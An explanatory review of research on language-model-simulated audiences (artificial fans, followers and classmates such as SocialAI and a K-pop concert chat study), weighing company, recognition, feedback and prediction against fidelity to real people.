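# Simulated audiences: when language models playing viewers can replace real people

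## What is a simulated audience, and what is it asked to replace?

A simulated audience is a set of viewers, followers or listeners that a language model generates. Their comments, likes and questions are shown to a person or replace human reactions in research. One example is SocialAI, a phone app that works as a social network in which every follower is artificial. A reviewer for the technology site Beebom chose the followers' temperaments and posted about a choice between two devices. A follower named Brandon Nihilist mocked both devices as overpriced, and another, Skeptical Sam, replied "the same junk, different logo." *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) describes a single user of the app dealing with dozens of such followers.

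### One model, many viewers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given, called the prompt. If a researcher prompts the model for a comment on a video, it produces one, usually rather bland. Adding a few lines that describe a person changes the comment to suit that person. Those lines are called a persona, and adding them is called persona conditioning. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) separates two uses of personas: some researchers invent them to stand for a whole population, as with Skeptical Sam, while others build each one from existing information about a particular individual.

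Suppose a model is given a summary of a six-minute video lesson on mending a punctured bicycle tyre and asked to respond as a particular viewer. As a retired mechanic, it might write "You pinched the tube with that lever, it'll be flat again by Tuesday." As a fourteen-year-old who has never taken a wheel off, it might write "wait how did you get the chain back on". As a commuter late for work, it might write "Could have been ninety seconds." Only the line or two describing the viewer changes each time, and the model doesn't need to see the video.

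In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built ten artificial fans who chat alongside a recorded performance of about four minutes. Every eight seconds, their system sent one request to one model. The request contained a written label for that moment of the show (the section of the song, who was singing, what the dancers were doing), the last ten chat messages, and each fan's persona and own recent messages. For each fan, the model returned a candidate message and whether the fan should speak.

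When the researchers removed the personas, every fan posted at nearly every turn, about 32 times a session, and at one point all ten fans at the same time posted "orbits assemble", a phrase copied from an example in the prompt. This is homogenisation, the tendency of simulated people to say much the same thing in much the same way. With personas, the count ranged from about 9 messages for a fan described as a lurker to about 32 for the most talkative. But conditioning was uneven, and telling the model who a fan was had more effect than telling it how often to type. A newcomer whose persona included the instruction to "type rarely" still averaged 31 messages.

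### From design tool to phone app

The technique began as a way to help people design online communities. Testing a forum with six friendly users gives its founder little idea of what will happen when thousands arrive, and by then the rules are hard to change. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimReddit, a tool that took a description of the planned community, its rules and ten sample personas. The language model GPT-3 expanded the ten personas into a thousand and wrote their posts and replies. After each reply, the thread had a roughly 65% chance of continuing. A designer could also add a troll to a conversation and test a moderator's response. The paper states that such simulations "will not predict the future". They were meant to show designers what might happen, including things they had not thought of.

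A year later, much the same group added memory to simulated people. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 characters in a small game town and kept a running record, in ordinary sentences, of what happened around each one. Before a character acted, the program scored these memories for recency, importance and relevance to the moment, and placed the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. Two or three times a day it also drew broader conclusions from the record, and it wrote and revised a plan for each character's day. The researchers made one character intend to hold a Valentine's party. Over two simulated days, twelve others heard about the party and five of them came.

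The characters were too agreeable. Others suggested unsuitable ideas for the party to its host, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. This is a defect in a simulated audience, because real crowds are often bored, rude or unwilling to go along. SimReddit had used the original version of GPT-3, which readily generated trolls.

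Both papers warned against using simulated people in place of real participants. Cost was also a barrier, since simulating two days in the game town had taken thousands of dollars in model fees. By September 2024 Michael Sayman, the sole developer of SocialAI, had released it as a free app. He told Axios, in *Your own private bot-world* (2024), that the idea came to him only once language models had grown more advanced. Yu and colleagues note that on another platform, Chirper, AI agents do all the posting and people can only watch. Simulated people had been used to think ahead about a community, and were now being offered as company and applause.

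### Five jobs of an audience

A real audience does at least five things, which are easy to mistake for one because they usually happen together.

An audience keeps people company. Someone may prefer watching a football match in a crowded bar to watching it at home, even if they don't speak to anyone there. Researchers call the feeling that others are there, in person or through a medium, social presence. A simulated audience succeeds at this job if the person feels accompanied, and it hardly matters whether its comments resemble those of any actual public. If its makers promise relief from loneliness, the person should also still feel less lonely some time after they stop using it.

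Recognition is harder to define. In *I've tried the new deliberately anti-social AI-only social media app*, a PC Gamer writer did not mind posts that got no replies. The writer felt that this silence made the replies that did come special, because a human being had given up time to write them. Simulated followers who answer everything within seconds cannot provide that contrast between silence and a reply. If recognition is a feeling, researchers can use a questionnaire to find out whether a simulation provides it. But if it requires another person to have paid attention and thought well of what they found, no simulation can provide it.

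Simulated feedback should be judged by whether it improves the work. A speech or drawing revised after simulated comments should do better with independent judges than one revised without them. Representativeness matters less here, because an objection that almost nobody in the real public would raise can still be correct. The SimReddit study did only half of this test. Fifteen of the sixteen designers revised their plans after reading the generated posts, and ten were pleased with how the next batch of posts had changed. Nobody opened the communities to real members, so the study shows that designers found the comments worth acting on, but not whether their communities would have fared better.

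People also use an audience to predict how a wider public will respond, as when a comedian tries a joke in a small club before a tour. The prediction succeeds if it matches what that public then does. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) gives a clean example of such a test. The news site Upworthy had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and logged their clicks. Jung and An took 2,892 pairs of these headlines and counted how often a model picked the one that readers had clicked more, which guessing would do half the time.

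Finally, an audience shows people what others think. Comments, likes, viewer counts and applause are social signals, which tell a person how others react. People tend to treat others' apparent approval as evidence that something is good or true, a tendency called social proof. For this job the signal has to depend on real opinions. A thermometer with its needle painted at twenty degrees is useless even when the room happens to be at twenty degrees. A simulation with a strong record of prediction does carry some evidence about what people think, as a forecast does, but a viewer count on a screen does not look like a forecast.

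### Who knows, and who is relying on it

The same generated comments can reach people in three different positions. One is the user who knows the comments are generated. According to the App Store listing for Friendly Apps' *SocialAI*, the app "does not have real users", so a person who downloads it can discount the praise or enjoy it anyway. Such a statement is disclosure, which means telling people who see a simulated social signal that no human produced it.

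Telling the user that an audience is simulated does not inform bystanders. 404 Media's *Men Use Fake Livestream Apps With AI Audiences to Hit on Women* describes apps that display thousands of artificial viewers. The phone's owner knows the viewers are artificial, but the woman in the bar who looks at the screen does not.

An analyst, such as a social scientist or a team that wants to know how readers will react to a headline before publishing it, uses the simulated audience's answers as data. Analysts know that a model wrote the answers, but they may not know how much those answers differ from the ones real people would have given, and they can't judge this from the fluency of the text.

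People can easily change position. A singer who plays new songs to a simulated crowd for company, and then books a larger hall because its responses were enthusiastic, has become a careless analyst.

### Believability and fidelity

Believability is how much a simulated reaction looks to a reader like something a person might have written. Fidelity is how closely simulated reactions match those of the real audience, both individually and in their distribution. A set of comments can be fully believable and still have very little fidelity. In the bicycle video example, 100 real viewers and 100 simulated ones might each leave a comment (the figures are invented).

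| Kind of comment | Real viewers | Simulated viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 40 | 80 |
| Complaint that the video is too long | 35 | 5 |
| Question about the repair | 15 | 15 |
| Joke or aside | 10 | 0 |

Suppose also that readers can do no better than chance at telling a simulated compliment from a real one, or a simulated complaint from a real one. The simulated comments are then as believable as they can be. The total variation distance between the two columns is half the sum of the gaps between them (40, 30, 0 and 10), which is 40 in 100. The sum is halved because each misplaced comment counts once as a surplus and once as a shortage. Four in ten simulated comments are therefore of the wrong kind. The maker of the video sees five complaints about its length instead of 35, and so leaves it at six minutes.

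Simulating more viewers does not correct the error. Ten thousand viewers from the same process would produce about 500 complaints, where a real crowd of that size would make 3,500, so the larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Even correct totals can mislead. If the 35 real complaints came from experienced cyclists and 35 simulated ones came from beginners, the totals would match but would still mislead a maker who wanted to know whether beginners can follow the lesson. A bare forecast that 35% of viewers will complain, on the other hand, may be accurate even though it looks nothing like a comment.

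The founding studies measured believability. To test SimReddit, Park and colleagues regenerated conversations for 50 Reddit communities that had opened after GPT-3's release, and showed participants one real and one generated conversation at a time. Participants mistook the generated conversation for the real one in 41% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When paid crowdworkers had written the imitation, the error rate was only 32%, so the model's conversations passed for real more often. This is a strong result, but comparing one pair of conversations at a time could not have revealed whether a generated community had far too few complaints. For the game town, where believability is a sensible thing to measure, Park and colleagues asked 100 evaluators to rank answers by how believable they were, and those from characters with full memories again ranked above those crowdworkers wrote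 in their place.

Later researchers also used believability as the measure in work that needed stronger evidence. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed studies that use language models to simulate societies and found that many relied only on subjective judgements of believability. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) reports that they counted 22 of 35 papers using believability as the main check. It adds that researchers often treat a convincing simulated individual as evidence that the whole simulation is valid.

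Where researchers have compared whole groups, simulated responses match human ones only modestly. Jung and An cite SimBench, a benchmark that pools 20 datasets of human responses, on which the best models scored 40.80 out of 100 for group-level fidelity. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), most studies that measured how much simulated behaviour varied found less variation than in human populations, and critical reviews describe a drift towards an "average persona". In a consumer app, the mix of simulated followers may not even be meant to represent a real public. The PC Gamer writer found that replies came in equal numbers from each type of follower selected at sign-up, so the balance of opinion under a post reflected the user's own settings.

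How closely a simulated audience must match a real one depends on its use. Larooij and Törnberg adopt the standard of operational validity from earlier work on simulation, under which a model's output must be accurate enough for its intended purpose. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) similarly distinguishes games or exploratory work, where simulated people can be useful as they are, from work that has to explain or predict. Forty misplaced comments in a hundred may not matter to someone who wants some chatter while mending a tyre, but they would ruin a forecast, and a bystander who took the comments for real would believe that four viewers in five had liked the video.

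## Can simulated viewers make watching alone feel shared?

Keeping someone company looks like the easiest part of an audience's role to simulate, because people can feel accompanied by comments that don't represent anyone's actual opinion. For twenty years, video sites in East Asia have given people watching alone a kind of company by showing them other viewers' old comments, and the early comment-writing programs imitated this.

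### Danmaku

In 2006 the Japanese site Niconico began to display viewers' comments on top of its videos. When someone types a comment while watching, everyone who plays the video later sees it slide across the picture at the same point. A popular scene can collect so many comments that they hide the picture, so the format is called danmaku, Japanese for "bullet curtain". It reached China a year later. The comments may be years old, but they appear as if their writers were watching now. *How danmaku features in video sharing platforms induce user co-experience through pseudo-synchronicity* calls the resulting feeling of watching with others at the same time "pseudo-synchronicity".

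Ni (2017), in *A Study of Danmaku Video on Attention Allocation, Social Presence*, showed about five minutes of a web series to 61 Chinese students in the United States. Seventeen saw it without comments, 20 with half-transparent comments and 24 with solid ones. On a seven-point questionnaire about social presence, 70% of the students with half-transparent comments and 75% of those with solid comments scored above the neutral midpoint of 4, but the averages were only 4.40 and 4.51. Ni did not put these questions to the students who saw no comments, because people in a pilot test had found it confusing to answer questions about other viewers when there were none. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the feeling of social presence came from the comments.

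Enjoyment, by contrast, was highest with half-transparent comments (5.91 out of 7), lower with none (5.60) and lowest with solid ones (5.05). Only the difference between the two kinds of comment was statistically significant. Solid comments gave students at least as much sense of other people as half-transparent ones, but made the video less enjoyable. Eye-tracking does not explain this difference. Students who saw comments spent less time looking at the middle of the picture than students who saw none, but the two kinds of comment did not differ significantly. All three groups remembered the scenes about equally well.

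Danmaku replays earlier viewers' comments, so it doesn't work for a recording that too few people have watched and commented on. Kim and colleagues give this as their reason for generating an audience. Unlike a stored comment, a generated viewer can also respond to what the person watching has just typed.

Programs that write such comments are older than today's chatbots. *LiveBot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2018) trained two models on 895,929 real comments from 2,361 videos, mainly to test whether a machine could handle moving pictures and language together. It scored the models by how well they ranked a set of candidate comments, and a model can do that well without making anyone feel less alone. *Semantic Frame Aggregation-based Transformer for Live Video Comment Generation* (Fatima, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3.2 million English comments from the streaming site Twitch for the same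 task.

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2021) did ask viewers how they felt, in *Promoting Mental Well-Being for Audiences in a Live-Streaming Game*, which looked at video game streams without a commentator. Their program filled in sentence templates with events from a fighting game. It added excited remarks whenever a "highlight score", based on the two fighters' points, actions and distance from each other, passed a threshold. Eight graduate students filled in a mood questionnaire before and after watching. Their score for negative feelings, on which 10 is the lowest possible, fell from 14.6 to 11.9 when the remarks followed the highlights and to 12.4 when they came at random. With only eight people, that half-point difference is very weak evidence that the timing mattered. Nobody watched the stream without comments, so the drop in both cases may have come from watching a game for a few minutes.

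### Building a crowd for a concert

Kim and colleagues used a language model to generate live chat for a recorded concert, a 2019 television performance of "Butterfly" by the South Korean girl group LOONA. The group's fans write a great deal in English online, so the model's training data probably included their slang and jokes. The researchers also read the live chat from another online K-pop performance. They sorted the comments into messages to the artist or other viewers, crowd reactions such as applause, private thoughts, and bursts of emotion. They also noted that fans often chanted the name of their favourite member, and they wrote the prompts with these habits in mind.

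The model, Qwen2.5-32B, could not see or hear the show and relied on labels that a person had written beforehand for each moment. The program sent it a request every eight seconds, adding a cue if the moment was a chorus or a well-known piece of choreography. The request also included a short style guide for the phase of the show (before, during or after the performance), with a few example comments. It contained each fan's own last six messages, so that the fan would not repeat them, and the ten latest messages from the whole chat, including any from the human viewer. Each new message could be one to eight words long. The program dropped messages from fans who were meant to stay silent and delayed each of the others by a random two to eight seconds so that they did not all appear at once.

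The model needed time to respond, so the program ran eight seconds ahead of the video. This kept the crowd's reactions close to the action but slowed conversation. A reply to anything the human viewer typed had to wait for the next request, then the eight-second lead, then the random delay. On those timings, it would appear 10 to 24 seconds after the viewer's message.

Each persona included an age, a gender, a home city and a way of chatting, and seven of the ten fans also had a favourite member of the group. Terry, a 31-year-old from Singapore, knows the group's history and can't resist answering newcomers' questions. Minji, a 25-year-old from Busan, mostly lurks until her favourite, Gowon, appears. According to her persona, a message from her "should feel like you finally couldn't hold it in".

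For comparison, the researchers built a second crowd without personas. They deleted the descriptions and shortened nicknames that hinted at a character, so "heejin_loop_anna" became "anna". The ten fans kept the general instructions, including "Most of the time, you silently watch," but they posted at nearly every turn. In a typical session, the most active fan posted only one more message than the least active, compared with 23 more when the fans had personas. Personas also made the chat as a whole more varied, with longer messages and fewer exact repeats.

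The two crowds also differed in temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Kim and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.2 for the crowd without personas, after these fans kept posting identical lines copied from the examples in the prompt. The higher setting favours variety, so the personas' true advantage in variety is, if anything, larger than the measured one.

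These findings are about text, and they are very consistent because the same program produced every session. The chat was also crowded. The average counts for the ten fans add up to about 318 messages a session without personas and 243 with them, over 32 turns of eight seconds, so even the crowd that included lurkers posted nearly one message a second.

### What the viewers felt

Eleven Korean K-pop fans, all fluent in English, took part. Each first watched the performance without chat, so that the song would be equally familiar in the two viewings being compared. They then watched it once with each crowd, in random order, and could type in the chat themselves. After each of these viewings, they rated how natural the crowd felt as a concert audience, from 1 to 7. They showed how connected they felt to it by choosing among pictures of two circles that overlap to different degrees. They also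 completed two questionnaires about their engagement and emotions. The average scores were as follows.

| Measure | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the crowd | 5.45 | 4.00 |
| Connectedness | 3.64 | 3.09 |
| Engagement | 3.95 | 3.86 |
| Pleasantness of emotion | 7.09 | 7.09 |
| Intensity of emotion | 6.18 | 6.09 |

The viewers found one crowd more natural, but that was the only statistically significant difference. They did not report feeling significantly closer to that crowd or enjoying themselves significantly more.

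Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in the interviews. Eight of the eleven viewers had not clearly noticed separate characters. One said, "I mainly focused on the overall atmosphere and trends of the chat." The researchers conclude that K-pop concert chat may work as a collective monologue, in which fans shout at the stage side by side, as they would in an arena, without expecting an answer. If so, giving each simulated fan a biography improves individual characters that viewers barely notice.

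That account would also explain the viewers' mixed feelings about repetition. They often described repeated comments and near-spam as realistic, though one said that repetitive patterns made the chat feel more AI-generated. Homogenisation is a serious fault when simulated viewers are used to measure opinion, but a crowd that is supposed to chant should have some of it, and a designer would have to get the amount and timing right.

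However, a simpler explanation for why viewers didn't notice the characters is that nobody can follow ten personalities at a message a second while watching a dance routine. The eight-word limit also left little room for character, replies to the viewer came late, and the simulated fans rarely addressed each other by name. The chat was a monologue partly because the researchers built it that way, so the interviews are weak evidence about how human fans chat. Testing a slower version with three or four fans would help separate the two explanations.

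The second part of the researchers' account concerns belonging. None of the eleven participants was a fan of LOONA. One wanted to join in but "could not match the members' names with their faces", and another found it hard to take part in English. The simulated viewers were mostly devoted fans exchanging references that the participants didn't share. Kim and colleagues plan to repeat the study with real LOONA fans.

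The interviews also contain the best evidence for simulated company. Six of the eleven said they had felt as if they were watching with others, and ten typed something in the chat. One said they joined in after noticing that the chat was discussing a moment they had also enjoyed. Several felt this company with both crowds. Perhaps roughly appropriate comments at the right moments are enough for a basic sense of company, and the personas add to it.

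### How far the concert study reaches

The finding of no difference in connectedness is weaker than it looks, because Kim and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which is meant for two separate groups of people. Each viewer rated both crowds, so the natural analysis would measure the change between each person's two scores. The Mann–Whitney test instead compares every score from one condition with every score from the other, 121 comparisons in all, without pairing the scores that came from the same person.

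Suppose a harsh viewer rates the two crowds 2 and 3, a generous one rates them 5 and 6, and everyone else's rating also rises by exactly one point. A paired analysis would detect this consistent increase, but an unpaired one might well miss it because the two sets of ratings are widely spread and overlap heavily. The choice of test could matter here, since the actual gap in connectedness was about half a point and the typical spread between people was nearly two. But with eleven people, even a paired test would reliably detect only a large effect.

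The one positive result also needs caution. Naturalness narrowly passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.045), and it was one of ten scores that the researchers compared. If the personas had made no difference and the ten scores were unrelated, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass. Several of the scores do overlap, which makes the chance lower but not negligible. The difference in temperature could also explain the result. A model at 1.2 produces more odd phrases than a model at 0.7, and viewers may have marked the second crowd down for those phrases rather than for its lack of personas.

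A larger sample and a better test would fix most of these problems, but not the choice of comparison. Both crowds were simulated, so the study can show that one simulation seems more natural than another, but not that either does what human fans do or is better than watching alone. The viewers did watch alone in the first, silent viewing, but they filled in no questionnaire afterwards. Six people said they felt accompanied, and we can't know how many would have said the same after watching LOONA perform to a studio audience with the chat switched off.

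To find out whether simulated viewers can replace real ones, researchers would have to show the same recording without comments, with real comments replayed as danmaku, with a live chat among human fans, and with generated fans. The generated fans would probably work better than no comments but worse than the live chat, and researchers could use the sizes of those two differences to judge how good a substitute they are. The danmaku condition would be especially useful because replayed comments can't answer the viewer, so any advantage of generated fans over them could come from the ability to respond. Such comparisons are feasible, since researchers who study one-to-one chatbots have already compared them with both a human stranger and watching YouTube, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

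### Simulated classmates

People also watch lectures alone, and students have more at stake than concert-goers. Classmates provide company, and they also ask questions that other students are afraid to ask.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Co-Learners*, added six simulated classmates to an online programming lesson. Each had one small window that seemed to show a webcam and another that seemed to show a shared screen. The webcam windows played clips of six hired actors typing, taking notes, looking confused, stretching and checking their phones, with a new clip every 90 to 180 seconds. When the student sent a message, GPT-4 wrote the reply, a synthetic voice could read it aloud, and the actor on the screen turned to face the student and appeared to speak. The simulated classmates also started conversations. If the student wrote no new code for a minute, one of them would offer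 to look over the student's code.

Twelve students used two versions of the system for 18 minutes, one with a tutorial on stacks and the other with a tutorial on sorting. In the full version, the classmates did everything described above. In the comparison version, the same six classmates worked silently, and the student could not speak to them or read their notes. The students rated overall social presence 3.7 out of 5 in the silent version and 4.3 in the full version. They rated the sense of being part of a group 2.8 and 3.9, respectively, and social interaction 2.7 and 4.0.

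The last of these increases was practically certain, because the silent version allowed no interaction. More surprisingly, the silent version scored well above the midpoint for social presence, though it showed only clips of strangers typing, with no conversation. One participant, a doctoral student and the most experienced programmer of the twelve, preferred it because it gave a studious atmosphere "without overwhelming chat messages". But the clips showed real people, so some of the social presence may be due to the actors and not to the simulation. The language model also didn't make the classmates seem distinct to everyone. Another student couldn't remember which classmate had said what, and reported that "it kind of felt like one system talking to me", which is close to what the concert viewers said about the fans.

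The students did not learn more with talkative classmates than with silent ones. Their average score on a five-question quiz rose from 2.5 to 4.3 with the silent classmates and from 2.5 to 4.0 with the talkative ones, and the difference between the two final scores was not significant. The quiz could not have shown much benefit, because seven of the twelve students got full marks after studying with the silent classmates. Wang and colleagues suggest that 18-minute sessions may be too short. Still, these results do not support the idea that feeling accompanied helps students learn more.

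Özdel, Sarpkaya and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Role of LLM-Driven Interactions on Attention and Cognitive Engagement*, studied classmates raising their hands to ask questions. Nineteen people wore virtual-reality headsets and each sat at the centre desk of a three-by-three classroom, with simulated students at the other eight desks. A simulated teacher explained a series of slides and paused for questions after each one. In one condition, one or two simulated students then asked something and the teacher answered. In the other, they stayed quiet and only the participant could ask. Each participant had two lessons, one on the double-slit experiment in physics and one on the history of video games, with questions from the simulated students in only one of them.

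In the physics lesson, participants spent 72% of their looking time on the board and the teacher when the simulated students asked questions, and 60% when they did not. They also found the lesson harder work with questions, scoring 60.5 on a standard workload questionnaire compared with 41.7 without them. In the lesson on video games, neither measure changed significantly, with workload scores of 43.6 and 42.6. Test results were higher with questions in both lessons (7.5 against 6.8 for physics, and 7.4 against 5.9 for video games). Neither difference was significant, though the one for video games came close.

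Özdel and colleagues think that a classmate's question helps everyone else notice which part of a difficult lesson deserves attention. That is plausible, but the experiment allows another explanation. The teacher answered each question, so people in the livelier classroom heard more physics. They may have looked at the board longer, and felt more tired afterwards, because there was more to take in. Adding a condition in which the teacher gives the same extra explanations without being asked would show whether the classmates themselves matter. The groups were also small. Each person had each topic in only one condition, so comparisons within a topic are between different people, with about ten in each group. The two topics also differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers rightly treat the contrast between them as exploratory.

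When asked directly, participants agreed that active students had improved their learning experience (an average of 4.0 out of 5) and, less strongly, that seeing others ask questions had encouraged them to do the same (3.6). But like the programming lesson study, this one compared a talkative simulated class with a quiet simulated class, and neither study included human classmates.

### Who is laughing?

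In all of these experiments, the researchers varied what the simulated people said and did. Older studies of recorded laughter instead varied who listeners believed was laughing.

Theatres paid for audience reactions long before anyone could record them. Baranowski, Teichmann and Hecht (2017), in *Canned Emotions*, trace the custom to ancient Greece and Rome, where some audience members were paid to laugh at set points. From the sixteenth century, French playhouses hired people to clap and others, called *rieurs*, to laugh. Radio and television began with live audiences and gradually replaced them with recordings.

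Recorded laughter does work to some extent. In their first experiment, Baranowski and colleagues showed 30 students short clips from comedies, scary films and neutral ones. They added eight to ten one-second bursts of laughter or screaming, or left the clip unchanged. The sounds changed how amused and how frightened the students said they were, but not how much they liked the clips. In a second experiment, people working for the researchers sat in the room and laughed or screamed themselves, and the effects were stronger. Real people in the room seem to have more influence than recordings, although a comparison between two separate experiments can't be exact.

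Earlier results vary more. Baranowski and colleagues describe studies in which laughter improved weak jokes but not good ones. In another study they describe, a laugh track made no difference to people's opinion of three episodes of an old American comedy series and lowered their opinion of the best one. Popular Science's *Laugh tracks trick our brains into thinking dad jokes are funny* reports an experiment in which 72 people rated 40 corny jokes. Any laughter made a joke seem funnier, but spontaneous laughter helped much more than laughter faked for the recording.

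Platow, Haslam and colleagues (2005), in *It's not funny if they're laughing*, tested whether it matters who is laughing. They played people a humorous recording with or without canned laughter, and told those who heard laughter that it came from either their own group or outsiders. Baranowski and colleagues add that the listeners were students and that their own group was students of the same university. Those who thought their own group was laughing laughed and smiled more, laughed for longer and rated the material as funnier than those who thought outsiders were laughing and those who heard no laughter.

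Platow and colleagues' listeners laughed more with their own group than with outsiders, so laughter doesn't spread only by a reflex that ignores who started it. Their beliefs about the crowd changed their behaviour as well as their opinion of the jokes. Baranowski and colleagues also describe a 1998 study by Lawson and others, in which laughter influenced people's judgement less when the experimenters said it was recorded than when they said it was live. Lawson and colleagues argued that only a live reaction counts as a genuine verdict on the joke. If so, canned laughter is much less persuasive as social proof once people know it is canned. How this kind of knowledge affects messages of support is a separate question, which later experiments with AI labels address directly.

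The viewers in the concert study sat among fans of a group they didn't follow, so the canned laughter results suggest they were unlikely to be influenced by the simulated audience, however good the personas. Repeating the study with real Orbits might produce the rise in connectedness that the first one lacked. But Platow and colleagues' listeners believed that people had laughed. An Orbit who knows that the other Orbits are generated is not among fellow fans, and it is unclear whether a persona that claims to love the same singer can make up for that.

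Watching with other people also means being noticed by them. In *Understanding and Supporting Co-viewing Comedy in Virtual Reality with Embodied Expressive Avatars*, Ohara, Yang and colleagues (2025) had eight groups of three people watch an animated comedy together through headsets. Group members could always hear one another. In half of the episodes, they could also see each other as cartoon-like figures on a sofa and press a control to make their own figure laugh. When the laughter was visible, people paid more attention to each other and caught each other's moods more easily. They also became more self-conscious about their reactions, and the groups developed unspoken rules about laughing when others laughed. Some participants wanted more distance.

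The ten simulated fans could not adjust to the viewer in a comparable way. The model received the viewer's messages in its chat history, but that history held only ten messages. At nearly one message a second, a viewer's message would have dropped out after one or two turns. The simulated fans could not be embarrassed for the viewer or remember an earlier joke. Some viewers liked this, and told Kim and colleagues that knowing the audience was artificial had taken away the pressure of chatting. One of Wang and colleagues' students, who was too shy to risk a mistake in a Zoom chat, also found the simulated classmates less stressful. Undemanding company may be better for people like these, but neither team gave them human company to compare it with.

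## What happens to people whose only followers are simulated?

The simulated fans at the concert and classmates in the programming lesson kept people company for a few minutes while those people focused on something else. In SocialAI, a phone app where every follower is artificial, the focus is on the user's own posts. The followers respond to whatever the user posts, so the user is the performer, and recognition matters at least as much as company.

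### A social network for one

A new user signs in, writes a short biography and picks follower types from a list that includes supporters, fans, critics and pessimists. Everyone starts with a million followers. Posting works much as it does on X or Threads, except that replies begin to appear immediately and no other person can see the post. The followers' names indicate their types, as with Practical Patty and Debate Diva in TechRadar's *SocialAI makes you the most important*. Quoting a reply brings more replies. To unlock trolls, haters and drama queens, PC Gamer's writer had to get five other people to sign up.

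Michael Sayman, who made SocialAI, told Axios that he missed using social media with a small circle of friends. As his following grew, he felt pressure to conform and to collect likes. He had also watched people air their relationship troubles in public. He compares the app to a diary, or to a letter the writer will never send, with instant feedback added. In an interview that the blog typesdigital (2024) reposted, he called it "a secondary option when that human isn't around".

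He has been less consistent about what the feedback should do. When he launched the app, he wrote that it would "help people feel heard" and would resemble a close-knit community. But he told Utterback, in *I tried the “social media” app where everyone has 1 million followers*, that it is "not designed to validate your ideas but rather to challenge them". He added that people most commonly use it to have their views challenged, and he told Axios that most users choose debaters and contrarians over fans. Neither interview includes figures for this. The two aims can conflict, since someone who posts about a miserable day probably doesn't want a debate. In the App Store, Friendly Apps recommends SocialAI for "therapy, journaling, or simply feeling heard", which is closer to the first aim.

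Sayman left SocialAI and joined Meta in October 2024, a month after the app's launch, according to The Org's *Michael Sayman*. By March 2026 he had moved to Whop, a New York company that serves online creators, according to his essay *I was Facebook's youngest engineer at 17* (2026) on the blog technewsforg33ks. SocialAI was still in the App Store in mid-2026, but it had not been updated since 28 September 2024. The tracking site AppGoblin estimated that it had about 25,400 installs and 1,600 monthly users, or roughly one user for every sixteen installs. People may have tired of simulated followers, but an app whose only developer left within weeks would probably have lost most of its users anyway.

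### What people wrote about it in public

Yu and colleagues studied SocialAI in two ways. They first collected 971 comments about the app from Reddit, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, App Store reviews and news sites. They removed duplicates, comments with no words and those by Sayman, which left 883. Two people sorted these independently and agreed closely.

The largest group of comments, 238, was about risks. In 86 of these, commenters feared that generated content will drown out human voices online, and in 72 they objected that artificial company isn't social at all. One commenter described "heaven banning", in which a platform secretly replaces someone's friends with models trained on their old posts. Only 15 comments were about people losing the habit or skill of dealing with each other, the risk most specific to the user.

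Another 163 comments were short verdicts, 96 of them favourable and 67 unfavourable. There were 102 technical complaints, including 43 about unrealistic replies, which often arrived all at once and at the same length, and 40 about access. Some people in the access group had posted something and received no replies. A further 86 comments gave reasons for trying the app, mostly emotional ones such as curiosity or disappointment with real social networks. Only 36 described support, of which 13 mentioned confidence or practice, 10 comfort, 7 being heard and 6 a quick thrill. These five groups add up to 625, so at least 258 comments fit none of them.

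Few of the comments about support clearly describe the commenter's own experience. Some predict what the app might do for other people. One person expected it to be "perfect as a first step in helping people with social anxiety", and another thought it could build the self-esteem of someone who had faced constant put-downs. Yu and colleagues also paraphrased some comments to protect privacy, which makes predictions harder to tell from reports. What looks like the same remark appears in their table as a prediction that the app "will make me feel more confident" and in their text as a statement that it does. The comments are good evidence of what people hoped and feared about simulated followers, but weak evidence of what happened to anyone who had them.

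### A week of daily use

For their second study, Yu and colleagues recruited 20 people through a US university and participants' acquaintances. Thirteen were aged 18 to 24, and only one was over 34. All were at least slightly familiar with AI companion apps, but none was an experienced user of SocialAI. The researchers chose newcomers so they could follow people from their first post. They asked each person to use the app every day for a week. Each morning they emailed a link to a diary form, where participants recorded how long they had used the app, why, what they had done there, how they had felt and whether it had affected their day. Participants received a $10 gift card.

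Two of the researchers sorted what people wrote into nine themes.

| Theme | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Homogenised replies | 80 |
| Shallow emotional connection | 41 |
| Feeling supported | 24 |
| Useful or thought-provoking replies | 20 |
| Feeling popular | 17 |
| Variety of perspectives | 14 |
| Tiredness from too many replies | 13 |
| Social pressure | 7 |
| Guilt or unease about the followers | 7 |

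These figures count mentions rather than people, so the 17 doesn't necessarily mean that 17 people felt popular. Each of the 20 participants wrote at most seven entries, one a day for a week. If each entry counted no more than once towards a theme, the 80 complaints of homogenised replies came from at least 12 people, and at least 4 people felt supported. All 20 could have done both, so the table doesn't show that more people noticed repetition than felt supported.

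The themes also differ in breadth. "Homogenised replies" covers messages that arrived at the same moment, messages that repeated one another, constant agreement and the lack of conversation between followers. The good experiences are spread over four themes. In total, there were 148 unfavourable mentions and 75 favourable ones, about two to one. Even that ratio may exaggerate the unhappiness, because repetition gives people something new to complain about every day, while the surprise of instant replies wears off.

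The week often began well for the participants, whom Yu and colleagues identify by number. P9 remarked on the instant replies on the first day, and P20 felt "like a celebrity". P4 was surprised that followers were still responding to a post he had written two days before, and felt that they were constantly noticing him. P2 wrote that the replies made her feel she was not alone.

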